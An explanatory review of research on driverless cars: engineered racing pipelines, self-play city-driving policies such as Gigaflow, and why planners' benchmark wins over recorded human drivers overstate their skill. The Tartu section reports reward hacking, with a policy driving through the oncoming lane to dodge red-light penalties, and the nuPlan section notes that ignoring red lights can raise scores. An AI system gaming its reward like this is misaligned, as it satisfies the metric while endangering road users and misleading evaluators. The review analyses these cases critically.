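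*(hu)Man vs. Machine* (Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues, 2026) compares human-driven and driverless cars at Formula Student Germany, where university teams build their own vehicles. The comparison uses the skidpad, where each car drives around two small circles in opposite directions. In 2019 the three best driverless cars were on average 70% slower than the three best human-driven cars. By 2025 the difference was 6.6%, while the human times had hardly changed. The skidpad tests only how close to the limit of grip a car can stay on a known path, and the human drivers may not be at elite level, so closing the gap here is easier than closing it against Kvyat.

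### How much of a driverless race car is learned

A driverless car's lap time alone doesn't show whether a learned policy was driving. The car may instead have followed a route that an optimiser computed in advance, with a non-learned controller keeping it on course. The TUM car that raced in 2024, which Hoffmann and colleagues describe in detail, mostly worked this way.

Before the race, an optimiser used a physical model of the car to calculate the fastest line around the circuit. The team divided the track into a grid and gave each cell a number that raised or lowered the grip assumed there. A value of 0.9, for example, limited the car's planned acceleration in that cell to 90% of its normal maximum. Engineers set and refined these numbers from test runs.

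During the race, the software repeatedly estimated the car's position by combining satellite navigation, motion sensors, and laser and radar scans matched against a stored map. It also detected other cars and predicted where each would go. Each time, a planner generated many possible paths for the next four seconds and rejected any that turned too tightly, left the track, broke a speed limit or needed more grip than the grid allowed. It scored the rest with a formula of six weighted terms, such as distance from the fastest line and risk of collision, and chose the best.

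An MPC controller then calculated the accelerations needed to follow the chosen path, and simpler feedback controllers turned them into steering, throttle and brake commands. The tyres' combined limit for braking and cornering is roughly a circle, which an earlier version of the MPC controller approximated with a diamond drawn inside it. The diamond covers only 64% of the circle's area, so the car left much of its grip unused when it braked and turned together. The team switched to an octagon, which covers 90%, and Hoffmann and colleagues credit the change with a significantly better lap time.

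The only neural network the TUM team describes detects other cars in laser scans, alongside a non-learned method that does the same job. On a solo lap there are no other cars to detect, so TUM's 2024 lap time is evidence about planning software and MPC, not about whether a learned policy can match a professional in a full-size car. The grid of grip values comes from data, but engineers interpreted that data between runs.

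The car that faced Kvyat in 2025 may have differed in places, since Lienkamp told Khaleej Times that the team had built a new controller. But he still listed its parts as sensors, localisation, prediction, planning and control, according to TUM MIRMI. NTU Singapore gives nearly the same list for the team that won at Imola. A team in the Indy Autonomous Challenge, an American series for driverless single-seaters, describes a similar pipeline in *From Zero to High-Speed Racing* (2025), and *LPV-MPC for Lateral Control in Full-Scale Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses MPC to steer a full-size car. Amaritei and colleagues compared one team from each of three competitions and found the same basic pipeline in all three. The narrowing gap to human professionals is therefore probably due mainly to better engineering, although teams do not publish everything they run.

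The cars' caution also comes partly from engineered software. In Britain's student competition, many teams make their cars follow the middle of the track, because leaving the track would invalidate the run. Amaritei and colleagues found that a racing line would cut the lap time by about 9.8%. Because engineers chose the slower path, such a car's lap time is a poor measure of how well its controller could drive.

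One reason to avoid learned policies is that they need practice, and practice in a full-size car risks expensive crashes. Hildisch and colleagues' small car could leave the track and try again. TUM had about two months to get its software working on a 550-horsepower car, and Hoffmann and colleagues point out that every accident strains the remaining parts and uses up track time. TUM therefore raised the car's permitted acceleration step by step, starting in slow corners and in bends with plenty of room to run off. An engineer can also change a grip value for one corner without affecting the others, whereas more training can change a policy's driving everywhere, as Sony's team found with GT Sophy. Training in simulation avoids the crashes but brings back the sim-to-real gap. The agent that beat a professional in a Lexus GT3 by over a second has done so only in a simulator.

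Engineered software has trouble with other drivers too. In 2024 TUM's car tried to pass an opponent that its software predicted would follow the usual line into a bend. The opponent braked earlier than predicted, and the two cars crashed. GT Sophy's developers had solved the same problem by training against more varied opponents. Amaritei and colleagues think that racing against people will require cars to weigh the risk of overtaking now against a better position later, and they suggest RL as a natural way to learn this. However, GT Sophy was weak at this kind of long-range strategy.

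## How well do policies trained by self-play drive in simulated traffic?

City driving takes little of the skill that wins races, because the car stays far from the limit of grip. The driver mainly has to predict what other road users will do, give way to some and get past the rest. Self-play lets a policy practise this with any number of other road users. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) took this idea much further than earlier work. Its policy, from an Apple project called Gigaflow, drove 1.6 billion km in simulation and never trained on a recording of a human driver.

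### How Gigaflow trains a driver

The Gigaflow simulator is fast because it leaves out a lot of detail. It draws no camera images, represents roads as four-sided tiles, and treats vehicles as rectangles that move by simple equations and crash when they touch. Eight graphics processors can therefore simulate 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. They produce 42 years of driving per hour, and a full training run produces about 9,500 years in under ten days.

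Gigaflow builds its worlds from eight synthetic maps in the CARLA driving simulator, with 136 km of road in total. It stretches, skews and mirrors the maps to make 128 versions, then places road users at random and gives each a destination. Traffic lights change at random intervals, and in a fifth of the worlds they are all off.

A single neural network controls every road user, including cyclists and pedestrians. Every 0.3 seconds it picks one of 12 combinations of changes to a road user's forward and sideways acceleration. It receives the nearby lanes, road edges and stop lines, and the position, size and speed of the 20 nearest road users, but not their destinations. It also receives the dimensions of the vehicle it is controlling, so it will squeeze a narrow vehicle past an obstacle but make a three-point turn with a long one.

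Copies of one network would normally all drive alike, so the team randomised the reward function, with each road user drawing its own weights at the start of an episode. The penalty for a collision is *α* + 0.1*v*, where *v* is speed in metres per second and *α* is a random number between 0 and 3. In a collision at 10 metres per second, a road user with *α* = 0 loses 1 point, the same amount it gains for reaching a waypoint, while one with *α* = 3 loses 4 points. Other random weights cover red lights, comfort and lane position.

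During training, the network received the reward weights of the driver it controlled but not those of the others, so each driver had to cope with the rest without knowing their driving styles. Some drivers were cautious, some ran red lights and a few drove against the flow. The team also made up to 5% of road users occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. After training, the researchers can choose a driving style by setting the weights.

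Most moments of driving teach the network very little, because nothing unexpected happens. Gigaflow discards moments whose outcomes the critic predicted almost exactly. This removed about 80% of the data and more than doubled the training speed. Some skills still took a very long time to learn. In a test where cars from several blocked lanes had to merge into one, all the cars merged reliably only after about 90 million km of training. Unprotected left turns and U-turns at a road closure became reliable only at the end of the full 1.6 billion km.

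### Scores on three benchmarks

The team tested the finished policy on three public benchmarks without any further training. All three use scores from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Length of each test | Other cars | Gigaflow | Best earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 1–3 km, several minutes | Rule-based, with staged hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 8–14 seconds | Rule-based | 93.8 | 92.2 |
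| Waymax | 8 seconds | Rule-based, on recorded paths | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

A single general policy beat all of the earlier programs, which is impressive because their developers had trained or designed each one for a single benchmark. On Waymax, the policy also scored slightly higher than the recorded human drivers, by a formula that the Gigaflow team devised.

The policy had practised on altered versions of CARLA's maps, so that simulator's roads were not entirely new to it. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars started from positions recorded in real traffic but then followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping a safe distance, so the abstract's claim that the policy drove "amidst human drivers" needs qualifying. IDM sets a car's acceleration to *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²], where *v* is its speed, *v*₀ its desired speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead and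 *s*\* its desired gap. The formula slows a car as it closes on the one ahead, but it doesn't model bluffing, hesitating or waving another driver through.

nuPlan in particular demands little negotiation. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, found that a planner that just follows its lane and checks for collisions can get a competitive score there.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision their policy had in nuPlan and Waymax. They judged that the policy could not have avoided any of its 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenarios, since most came from errors in the recorded data or from pedestrians who walked into the car. In Waymax, they held the policy responsible for five of its 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The developers were judging their own policy, although they published videos of the failures.

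### Does the policy drive like a person?

A policy that has never trained on human driving could be safe and still behave strangely. To measure realism, the team used the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which gives a program 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and has it simulate the next eight seconds many times. The program scores higher if the real road users' behavior is likely according to its simulations.

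Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report a score of 0.62 for Gigaflow, compared with 0.72 for recorded human traffic and 0.66 for the best program trained on human data. Gigaflow beat several programs that had learned from human recordings, which is surprising because it trained without any. But even a policy that keeps every road user stationary gets 0.50, so Gigaflow closes only about half the gap between that policy and the recorded traffic. It did best on avoiding collisions and worst on speed, where its likelihood score was 0.26, against 0.56 for the recorded drivers.

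### Three million kilometres between incidents

The project's best-known figure comes from a longer test, in which the policy drove more than 3 million km on average, or 17.5 years without a break, before it hit something or left the road. That is an average speed of about 20 km/h. The paper gives human drivers' rates as one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

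The policy's apparent safety advantage depends heavily on which human figure it is compared with. Dividing the policy's figure by each human figure would make it 3.6 times as safe as the average American driver and 121 times as safe as a San Francisco ride-hail driver. The two human figures differ by a factor of 33 because one counts only crashes reported to police, across the whole country, and the other describes ride-hail cars in one dense city. We can therefore learn little about the policy from either ratio.

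The policy would compare better with human drivers if incidents were counted the same way for both. Gigaflow counts any contact and any departure from the road, while many minor human crashes are never reported to the police. The American figure also counts a two-car crash once over the distance driven by all cars, whereas Gigaflow measures how far a single car drives before it has an incident.

The test conditions have the opposite effect, and they matter much more. Every other driver was a copy of the policy, and the researchers set them all to the most cautious end of the range for collisions. No driver was drunk, distracted or in a hurry. The narrowest road user was 1.5 metres wide, so there were no pedestrians or cyclists. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, returned the traffic lights to a regular pattern, and made each car drive as if it were 10 cm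 larger than it was. The cars made 15 decisions a second, compared with about three in training. Human crash rates include crashes caused by other people's mistakes, bad weather and worn tyres.

Gigaflow's benchmark results depend heavily on who else is on the road. The team blamed the policy for five collisions in Waymax's roughly 98 hours of driving, or one every 20 hours. Among copies of itself, the policy went several thousand times longer, 17.5 years, without an incident of any kind. The Waymax scenarios start in the middle of traffic and some contain faulty data, so one collision every 20 hours isn't a crash rate for real roads either. But it is the better guide to how the policy does among cars that drive differently.

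The team presents the 3 million km as evidence of a robust traffic simulator and says that claims about the physical world would need further work. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, cite the same two human figures and conclude that RL drivers are still far below the human standard. They trained their policies for a day on one graphics processor. In 10,000 unseen scenes, 99.81% of the simulated road users reached their goals and 0.44% collided. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so this collision rate means at least one collision per 34 minutes of driving. At 20 km/h, a San Francisco ride-hail driver would go about 1,240 hours between crashes.

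### The attempt to build on Gigaflow in Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu published results from their own self-play project. They hope to use a policy trained this way to drive a real car through the city one day. They trained two networks, each about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's, using a publicly available simulator and a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. One resembled Gigaflow's network with a memory added, and the other was a Transformer, the design behind most large language models. Both scored far below Gigaflow on CARLA.

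| Benchmark | Tartu, Gigaflow-like network | Tartu, Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

Scale probably explains part of the gap, since the Transformer had 57 years of practice and Gigaflow had 9,500 years. The Tartu policies had also never trained on CARLA's maps. At first they could hardly drive in CARLA, because the cars responded differently to the controls. They made progress only after the team randomly varied the strength of steering and acceleration during training.

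The Transformer scored low on CARLA mostly because it broke traffic rules, took wrong turns and got stuck. It hit other vehicles about as often as Gigaflow did.

Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which the training rules allowed and CARLA's did not. The other 16% were reward hacking, in which the policy drove round the stop line through the oncoming lane. More training would not necessarily remove this behaviour, because the reward function permits it. The researchers suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction on red.

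Tartu's map stores stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line, so the team gave no reward for stopping at either. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations, the policy drove past the sign when it had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24% it gave way, but in the wrong place. In 14% it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

The team then staged 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other without learning who has the right of way. This works when both cars run the same policy, but human drivers would expect the car on the main road to go first.

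The same weakness appeared in other traffic. When the policy pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, both cars sometimes braked and never moved again. In some of the Waymax failures, it cut into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle ran into it. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relies too heavily on others to cooperate. At zebra crossings, it stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians. When pedestrians were already walking across, it drove in front of them in 15% of cases.

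Sisask and colleagues say that the collision rates are still too high for real roads. Their policies also receive the exact position of every nearby object, including objects behind walls, which a real car cannot detect. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few if any on-board sensors could supply the data that large-scale self-play uses. Rowe and colleagues have begun to address this problem with a simulator that renders simple camera-like views during self-play. They report that the driving carries over to real images after a small adaptation step.

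### Conventions that people do not share

Driving, unlike chess, is partly a matter of coordination. Suppose two groups of policies train separately, and one settles on driving on the left and the other on the right. Each group would drive without crashing among its own members, but the two would crash as soon as they met. A reward for arriving safely does not favour the convention that people use. GT Sophy's developers found a milder form of this problem when agents that had raced only copies of themselves ran into the back of humans who braked early.

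Distelzweig and colleagues tested how a self-play policy drives among different kinds of simulated cars, using 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, and otherwise gets up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. The policy scored 59.5 among cars that ran the same kind of policy, 45.1 among IDM cars and 37.1 among replayed human drivers. Part of the drop comes from log replay, since recorded cars cannot brake for anyone, and a rule-based planner also fell from 29.2 to 20.7 among replayed drivers. But log replay doesn't explain the whole drop, because the self-play policy lost more than 20 points and also did worse among IDM cars, which do react. The policy had a much simpler reward than Gigaflow's, so we can't tell from this test how Gigaflow would have done.

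More self-play helps less and less. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the remaining failures of a well-trained policy are timeouts, in which the car keeps giving way until time runs out. They took a policy that had trained for 100 billion steps, returned it to a moment before each failure, and had it try again in a bolder or more cautious style. They then trained it to copy the retries that succeeded without harming other cars, which raised its scores with only 1% more practice. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training one car among replayed and rule-based traffic.

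### Adding half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combine self-play with a small amount of imitation learning. They first train a network to imitate 200 nine-second recordings, 30 minutes in total, of expert drivers in Waymo's cars. On its own, this network reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes with replayed human traffic.

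The team then freezes the imitator and trains a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The reward is simple: +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training also minimises a penalty for driving unlike the imitator:

*λ* × Σ *τ*(*a*) log [*τ*(*a*) / *π*(*a*)]

Here *τ*(*a*) is the probability that the imitator would choose action *a* in the current situation, *π*(*a*) is the probability that the new policy would choose it, and the sum runs over all possible actions. The weight *λ* is 0.075. If the two agree, the penalty is zero. If the imitator would brake gently half the time and the policy would do so only 5% of the time, that action adds 0.5 × log 10, or about 1.15, to the sum, before weighting. The policy can still depart from the imitator to avoid a crash, because the reward for avoiding one outweighs the small penalty.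 When several ways of driving are equally safe, the penalty favours the most human-like one.

The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 unseen scenes in which all the other road users were replayed recordings of people.

| | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Reached the goal without either | 96.7% | 96.8% |
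| Average distance ahead of or behind the human along the route | 13.3 m | 5.6 m |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |

The human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the car left the road more often, so the overall success rate hardly changed. The data mainly changed how the policy drove around other people. It kept larger gaps, cut in less and gave way more often at junctions. It also took longer to finish a scene, 6.4 seconds on average compared with 3.8 without human data. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23% to 2%.

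Imitation alone needed far more data. A leading imitation model caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes when trained on the same 30 minutes of recordings, and still did in 1.6% when trained on 52 days. It got the highest realism score, 0.755, so resembling human traffic does not guarantee safe driving.

The method uses more real-world data than the figure of 30 minutes suggests. The self-play scenes used road layouts, starting positions and goals from 50,000 Waymo recordings. With only ten such scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 14%. This scene data is cheaper to collect than good human driving, but it still comes from cars with sensors on real streets.

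*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) suggests that a human-like starting point also keeps policies from developing conventions that only their own copies share. Policies from separate training runs drove together about as well as each did with copies of itself. The paper attributes this to starting all the policies from an imitation policy and keeping them close to it. However, none of the pairs included a person.

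In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, Cornelisse and colleagues found that the policy trained with 30 minutes of human data caused collisions in 2.6% of runs, against 4.9% for self-play alone. They note that some of these collisions were almost impossible to avoid because a replayed car cut in abruptly. Even the 0.7% rate on ordinary scenes means at least one at-fault collision per 21 minutes of driving. That rate is higher than it would be among real people because replayed drivers cannot brake or swerve. But they also cannot be confused by what the policy does, which may lower the rate.

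## What does it show when a planner scores higher than the human driver on a benchmark?

In September 2026 Xiaomi published DriveZero, a planner that scored 95.3 out of 100 on the widely used NAVSIM benchmark, against 94.8 for human drivers. A planner is a policy that outputs a short path and leaves the steering and braking to other software. DriveZero works from camera images. According to Xiaomi's technical report, *DriveZero*, it is the first planner working directly from sensor data to beat the human score on this benchmark.

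The human drivers were not competing when they drove the city routes. Sensors on their cars recorded the traffic, and the benchmark later scored the recordings.

### How DriveZero learned to plan

Xiaomi's team first used RL to train DriveRL, a policy that received privileged information. They then trained the camera planner to reproduce the paths DriveRL would drive.

DriveRL was trained in simulations built from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded city driving that is also a benchmark. Each simulation started from one of 922,703 recorded scenes, and DriveRL controlled the recording car for up to 22 seconds. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements in half of the simulations and followed the distance-keeping formula IDM in the rest. Occasionally, a car ahead braked hard without warning, which rarely happens in the recordings.

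DriveRL's reward function subtracts 1 point for a collision and more for leaving the road at speed, and adds 0.5 for reaching a goal point. At all other steps, DriveRL can earn up to 1/110 of a point. The amount depends on the product of six scores between 0 and 1, for qualities such as comfort, lane position and distance from a collision, so a very low score on one cancels good scores on the others. Training ran 196,608 worlds at once on 96 graphics processors, took about 21 hours and covered up to 330 years of simulated driving.

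Xiaomi describes DriveRL as learning without human demonstrations. DriveRL never copied a person's steering or speed, but its goal points in training came from where the recorded human-driven car went next.

The camera planner receives images from four cameras, the car's own motion and a navigation command. It proposes 64 four-second paths, and training moves the closest one towards DriveRL's path. Another part of the network predicts each path's score on each part of the NAVSIM formula, and DriveZero picks the path with the highest predicted total. Its training therefore prepared it for this test. The version that scored 95.3, called DriveZero-Scale, also trained on 237,000 simulated scenes. Without them, DriveZero scored 94.8, the same as the human drivers.

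### Four seconds, scored by a formula

NAVSIM's main test set, navtest, contains 12,146 real scenes (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025, *SIMSCALE*). For each scene, the planner submits one path for the next four seconds, and a simulator moves the car along it. The human's entry is the path the recorded driver took. Other road users repeat what they did in the recording, whatever the car does. *S2Planner* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that a good score in this setting does not establish how a planner would perform in interactive traffic.

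The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) combines five parts:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

- **NC**, no at-fault collisions, falls to zero if the car causes a crash with another road user.
- **DAC**, drivable-area compliance, is zero if the car leaves the road surface.
- **EP**, ego progress, is the distance covered along the route compared with what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed would cover.
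- **TTC**, time to collision, is zero if the car gets so close to another road user, at its current speed, that a crash is imminent.
- **C**, comfort, is zero if the car accelerates, brakes or turns too sharply.

Each part runs from 0 to 1 in a single scene, and the published tables show the averages multiplied by 100. A car that drives safely and comfortably but covers only 80% of the reference distance scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 92 out of 100. A car that covers the full distance but comes too close to another vehicle scores 58, and one that causes a crash scores 0.

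### The human's missing points

Both *DriveZero* and Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, list the human's average for each part. The recorded drivers got 100 for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress:

(5 × 87.5 + 5 × 100 + 2 × 99.9) / 12 = 94.8

They lost 5.2 points in total, and nearly all of them for progress. Comfort cost them less than 0.02.

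The human driver's perfect safety scores are partly a result of the test's design. The benchmark replays the driver's recorded path in the recorded traffic, so if the driver had no accident in reality, the replay has none either.

The progress score uses PDM-Closed, a program with exact data about the scene, as its reference. PDM-Closed scores 99.9 for progress but only 89.1 overall, because it causes a collision in roughly one scene in 20 and often gets too close to other vehicles. The human therefore loses points for being slower than a program that drives much less safely.

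Some of the human's slowness was probably unnecessary. *DriveZero* shows scenes in which the recorded driver hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear, while Xiaomi's planner moves off smoothly. But if a driver waits because a pedestrian might step out, and the pedestrian stays on the pavement, the driver loses as many points as one who is daydreaming. The formula scores only what happened in those four seconds, although much of careful driving is guarding against things that usually don't happen.

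### Where DriveZero's extra points come from

The subscores show how each system reached its total. DriveRL and PDM-Closed had exact data about the scene, while both versions of DriveZero used cameras.

| | PDMS | No at-fault collisions | Drivable area | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 94.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 89.1 | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 99.9 |
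| DriveRL | 95.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 91.5 |
| DriveZero | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 100 | 93.1 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 95.3 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 92.5 |

DriveZero-Scale beat the human only on progress, by five points. Progress has a weight of 5/12 in PDMS, so this lead added about 2.1 points to its overall score. It did worse than the human on collisions, drivable area and time to collision, which together lowered its score by about 1.6 points, leaving it about half a point ahead.

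Applying the formula to DriveZero-Scale's averages gives 94.4 rather than its score of 95.3, because NAVSIM scores each scene before averaging and failures tend to occur in the same scenes. A path that ends in a crash usually fails on time to collision too, but it can lose that scene's points only once.

DriveZero-Scale lost 0.8 points for collisions, which corresponds to about 97 of the 12,146 scenes if each collision reduced a scene's score to zero. The test set covers 13.5 hours of driving, so this is about one at-fault collision every eight minutes. The rate would be lower in traffic that reacts to the planner, but a collision every eight minutes would be unacceptable for a human driver.

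The formula lets extra progress offset crashes because progress counts in every scene and crashes are rare. A planner that matched the human in every other respect and gained five points of progress could cause a crash in one of every 46 scenes and still tie. At four seconds per scene, that is a crash about every three minutes. These weights make the total score a poor measure of whether a planner is safer than a person, though they may be reasonable for ranking planners that all crash sometimes.

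The extra progress doesn't seem to come from RL. Xiaomi also trained a smaller version of DriveZero to copy the recorded human paths, but still had it pick the proposal with the best predicted score. This version got 92.0 for progress, well above the people it copied. It was trained to choose the human-like path that NAVSIM would score highest, and NAVSIM's formula gives higher scores to faster paths than people usually drive. Kirby and colleagues' planner, DrivoR, selects paths in a similar way. It learned from human paths and can also learn from a sped-up copy of each one. With extra simulated training scenes, DrivoR scored 94.6 overall and 91.6 for progress.

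A margin of half a point is also small for this test. *Adaptive-WAM* (Ang, Yang and Wang, 2026) describes planning scores as highly saturated and often tied, so a small share of the scenes decides the ranking. A larger vision network raised DriveZero's score by 0.4 points, nearly as much as the margin over the human. Xiaomi compared several designs on the same test scenes it used for the final result, which can favour designs that happen to suit those scenes. Similarly, Lu and colleagues picked the best version of their planner by its score on the test set, and they say its score of 88.03 is therefore not an unbiased estimate.

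### A replayed human on nuPlan

NAVSIM scores one four-second plan at a time. nuPlan is a closed-loop test, and in the version Xiaomi used, the policy drives for 15 seconds. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, safety, comfort and compliance with rules such as the speed limit. In non-reactive mode, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. In reactive mode, IDM controls most of the other vehicles, so they respond to the car being tested.

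The human's entry in both modes is the same recording, replayed. *DriveZero* reports these scores for three sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Other traffic | Replayed human | DriveRL | DriveRL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 (1,118) | Recorded | 93.53 | 95.16 | 1.6 |
| Val14 | Reactive | 80.32 | 94.25 | 13.9 |
| Test14-hard (272) | Recorded | 85.96 | 89.97 | 4.0 |
| Test14-hard | Reactive | 68.80 | 89.18 | 20.4 |
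| Test14-random (261) | Recorded | 94.03 | 94.50 | 0.5 |
| Test14-random | Reactive | 75.86 | 95.00 | 19.1 |

DriveRL scores about the same in both modes, while the human loses 13 to 18 points when the traffic becomes reactive. The human's driving is the same recording in both modes. In reactive mode, IDM might slow the car in front earlier than its real driver did, and the replayed human then drives into the back of it, though the real person would have braked. The human's reactive score therefore measures how badly the recording fits a situation that never happened, and is very weak evidence about human skill.

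In Xiaomi's table, a car that simply follows IDM scores 74.42 on Test14-random in reactive mode, almost as much as the replayed human. On Val14, eight of the 12 earlier planners beat the human in reactive mode, but only one of 11 did in non-reactive mode. A paper can therefore truthfully report that its planner "exceeds the human" in nuPlan's reactive mode when most rival planners do too.

DriveRL's lead of 0.5 to 4 points in non-reactive mode is better evidence. In that mode, the human's recorded driving fits the surrounding traffic, while DriveRL has to cope with cars that can't respond when it drives differently. Xiaomi raised the lead on Test14-random from 0.5 to 1.9 points by adding a search before each decision. The search simulates the next second for up to 64 actions and switches to an alternative only if it looks clearly better.

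DriveRL also had some advantage in reactive mode, because the IDM traffic in half of its training worlds closely resembles the test traffic. Xiaomi suggests that IDM traffic also explains why self-play gave its policy no consistent advantage on nuPlan, since such traffic does not reward more natural interaction. Gigaflow's policy came within half a point of DriveRL on Val14 in reactive mode.

The nuPlan score also does not account for red lights, and neither does the reward function that produced DriveRL's results. In a smaller experiment, Xiaomi counted how often a policy ran a red light in scenes where the recorded human had obeyed the signal. Adding a red-light term to the reward cut the rate from 3.88% to 2.03%, but it also lowered the policy's nuPlan score in all six settings, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. A policy can thus raise its score by obeying traffic lights less often than people do,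 and these drops are similar in size to DriveRL's lead over the human in non-reactive mode. Xiaomi acknowledges that the total score does not capture the improvement in compliance and reports the violation rate separately.

### How replayed traffic changed one policy's score

Simulated traffic can have a very large effect on a score, as *ARGUS* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) showed in November. The team, at the French research group valeo.ai, trained a policy by self-play for 60 billion steps. The policy's input was simple drawings of what a car's cameras would show, with roads, vehicles and traffic lights in flat colours.

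The team then tested the policy on AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds real drives of about 20 seconds. The policy scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or strays more than four metres sideways from the recorded path. Otherwise it gets full marks for covering at least 80% of the recorded route, and proportionally less for a shorter distance. The other cars repeat their recorded movements.

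The self-play policy scored 61.1 out of 100. In 147 of the 441 scenes, another car ran into it from behind. The policy often drove more slowly than the recorded driver had, and replayed cars don't brake for a slower car ahead. AlpaSim doesn't count such a collision as the policy's fault, but the policy covers less of the route and loses points.

Yin and colleagues then trained the policy for another 342 million steps, less than 1% of the original training. For three quarters of these steps, it drove among replayed cars in recorded scenes and lost half a point whenever one of them hit it from behind.

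| | After self-play | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 61.1 | 89.3 |
| Average progress along the route | 61.6% | 92.9% |
| Scenes in which another car hit it from behind | 147 | 13 |
| Scenes failed through an at-fault collision | 24 | 17 |
| Scenes failed by leaving the road | 7 | 1 |

About two thirds of the 28-point gain came from scenes in which the policy had been hit from behind, collisions that Yin and colleagues call an artefact of log replay. Most of the gain reflects adaptation to simulated drivers who never brake for it. The policy also caused fewer crashes, and its average speed rose by 38%. Part of that increase may be useful on a road, where a car much slower than the surrounding traffic is a nuisance and sometimes a danger. On another simulator, HUGSIM, the extra training lowered the policy's score from 75.7 to 71.2.

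A replayed human has an advantage in non-reactive traffic because the real cars behind that person had already adjusted to their speed. In reactive traffic, the replayed human is at a disadvantage instead. The valeo.ai team reports no human score on AlpaSim, but its result suggests that a policy's rank against a recorded driver can depend on whether the cars behind can brake.

### The human's position under NAVSIM v2

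The second version of NAVSIM uses a new formula, the Extended PDMS (EPDMS), which also deducts points for running red lights, driving in the wrong direction and failing to keep to the lane. Another new part, extended comfort, checks whether successive plans fit together smoothly.

Tian and colleagues report scores under the new formula for the 12,146 scenes of navtest. The recorded human scored 90.3, and the planners they tested there scored between 81.5 and 85.9, even though some had trained on extra simulated scenes. These planners covered about as much distance as the human, with progress scores between 87.1 and 89.9 against the human's 87.4. They lost points mainly for leaving the drivable area or producing plans that were inconsistent with one another. Two versions of one planner design scored below 60 for extended comfort, against the human's 90.1.

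The planners in that comparison are weaker than DriveZero. The best of them, DiffusionDrive, scored 88.1 on the original formula. *DriveZero* does not report an EPDMS on navtest, so it is unclear whether Xiaomi's planner would still beat the human under the new formula.

*DriveZero* reports its EPDMS on a different test set, navhard, where DriveZero-Scale scored 57.1, which is not comparable with the human's 90.3. Navhard's first stage has 244 difficult real scenes, and its second has 4,164 synthetic scenes in which the car starts from a shifted position or angle and has to recover. No person drove from those positions, so there is no human recording to score. The combined score is also close to the product of the two stage scores, which were 82.3 for the real scenes and 69.1 for the synthetic ones. The human recordings affect a planner's navhard score only by exempting it from some penalties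 in scenes where the recorded driver also failed.

The ranking of planners can also change with the scoring formula. DriveRL scored highest of Xiaomi's systems under the original formula, but on navhard its extended comfort score was only 18.2 in the real scenes and 10.9 in the synthetic ones. DriveZero-Scale, which learned from DriveRL, scored 44.4 and 44.0 on extended comfort and had a higher overall score, 57.1 to 55.6.

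### What a higher score is good evidence for

NAVSIM is most useful for comparing planners with each other, because they are all scored on the same scenes with the same formula. TransFuser, a 2022 planner that uses cameras and a laser scanner, scored 84.0 and lost 7.2 points on drivable area, while DriveZero-Scale lost 0.6. That twelvefold drop is substantial and much more informative than the half-point lead over the recorded drivers.

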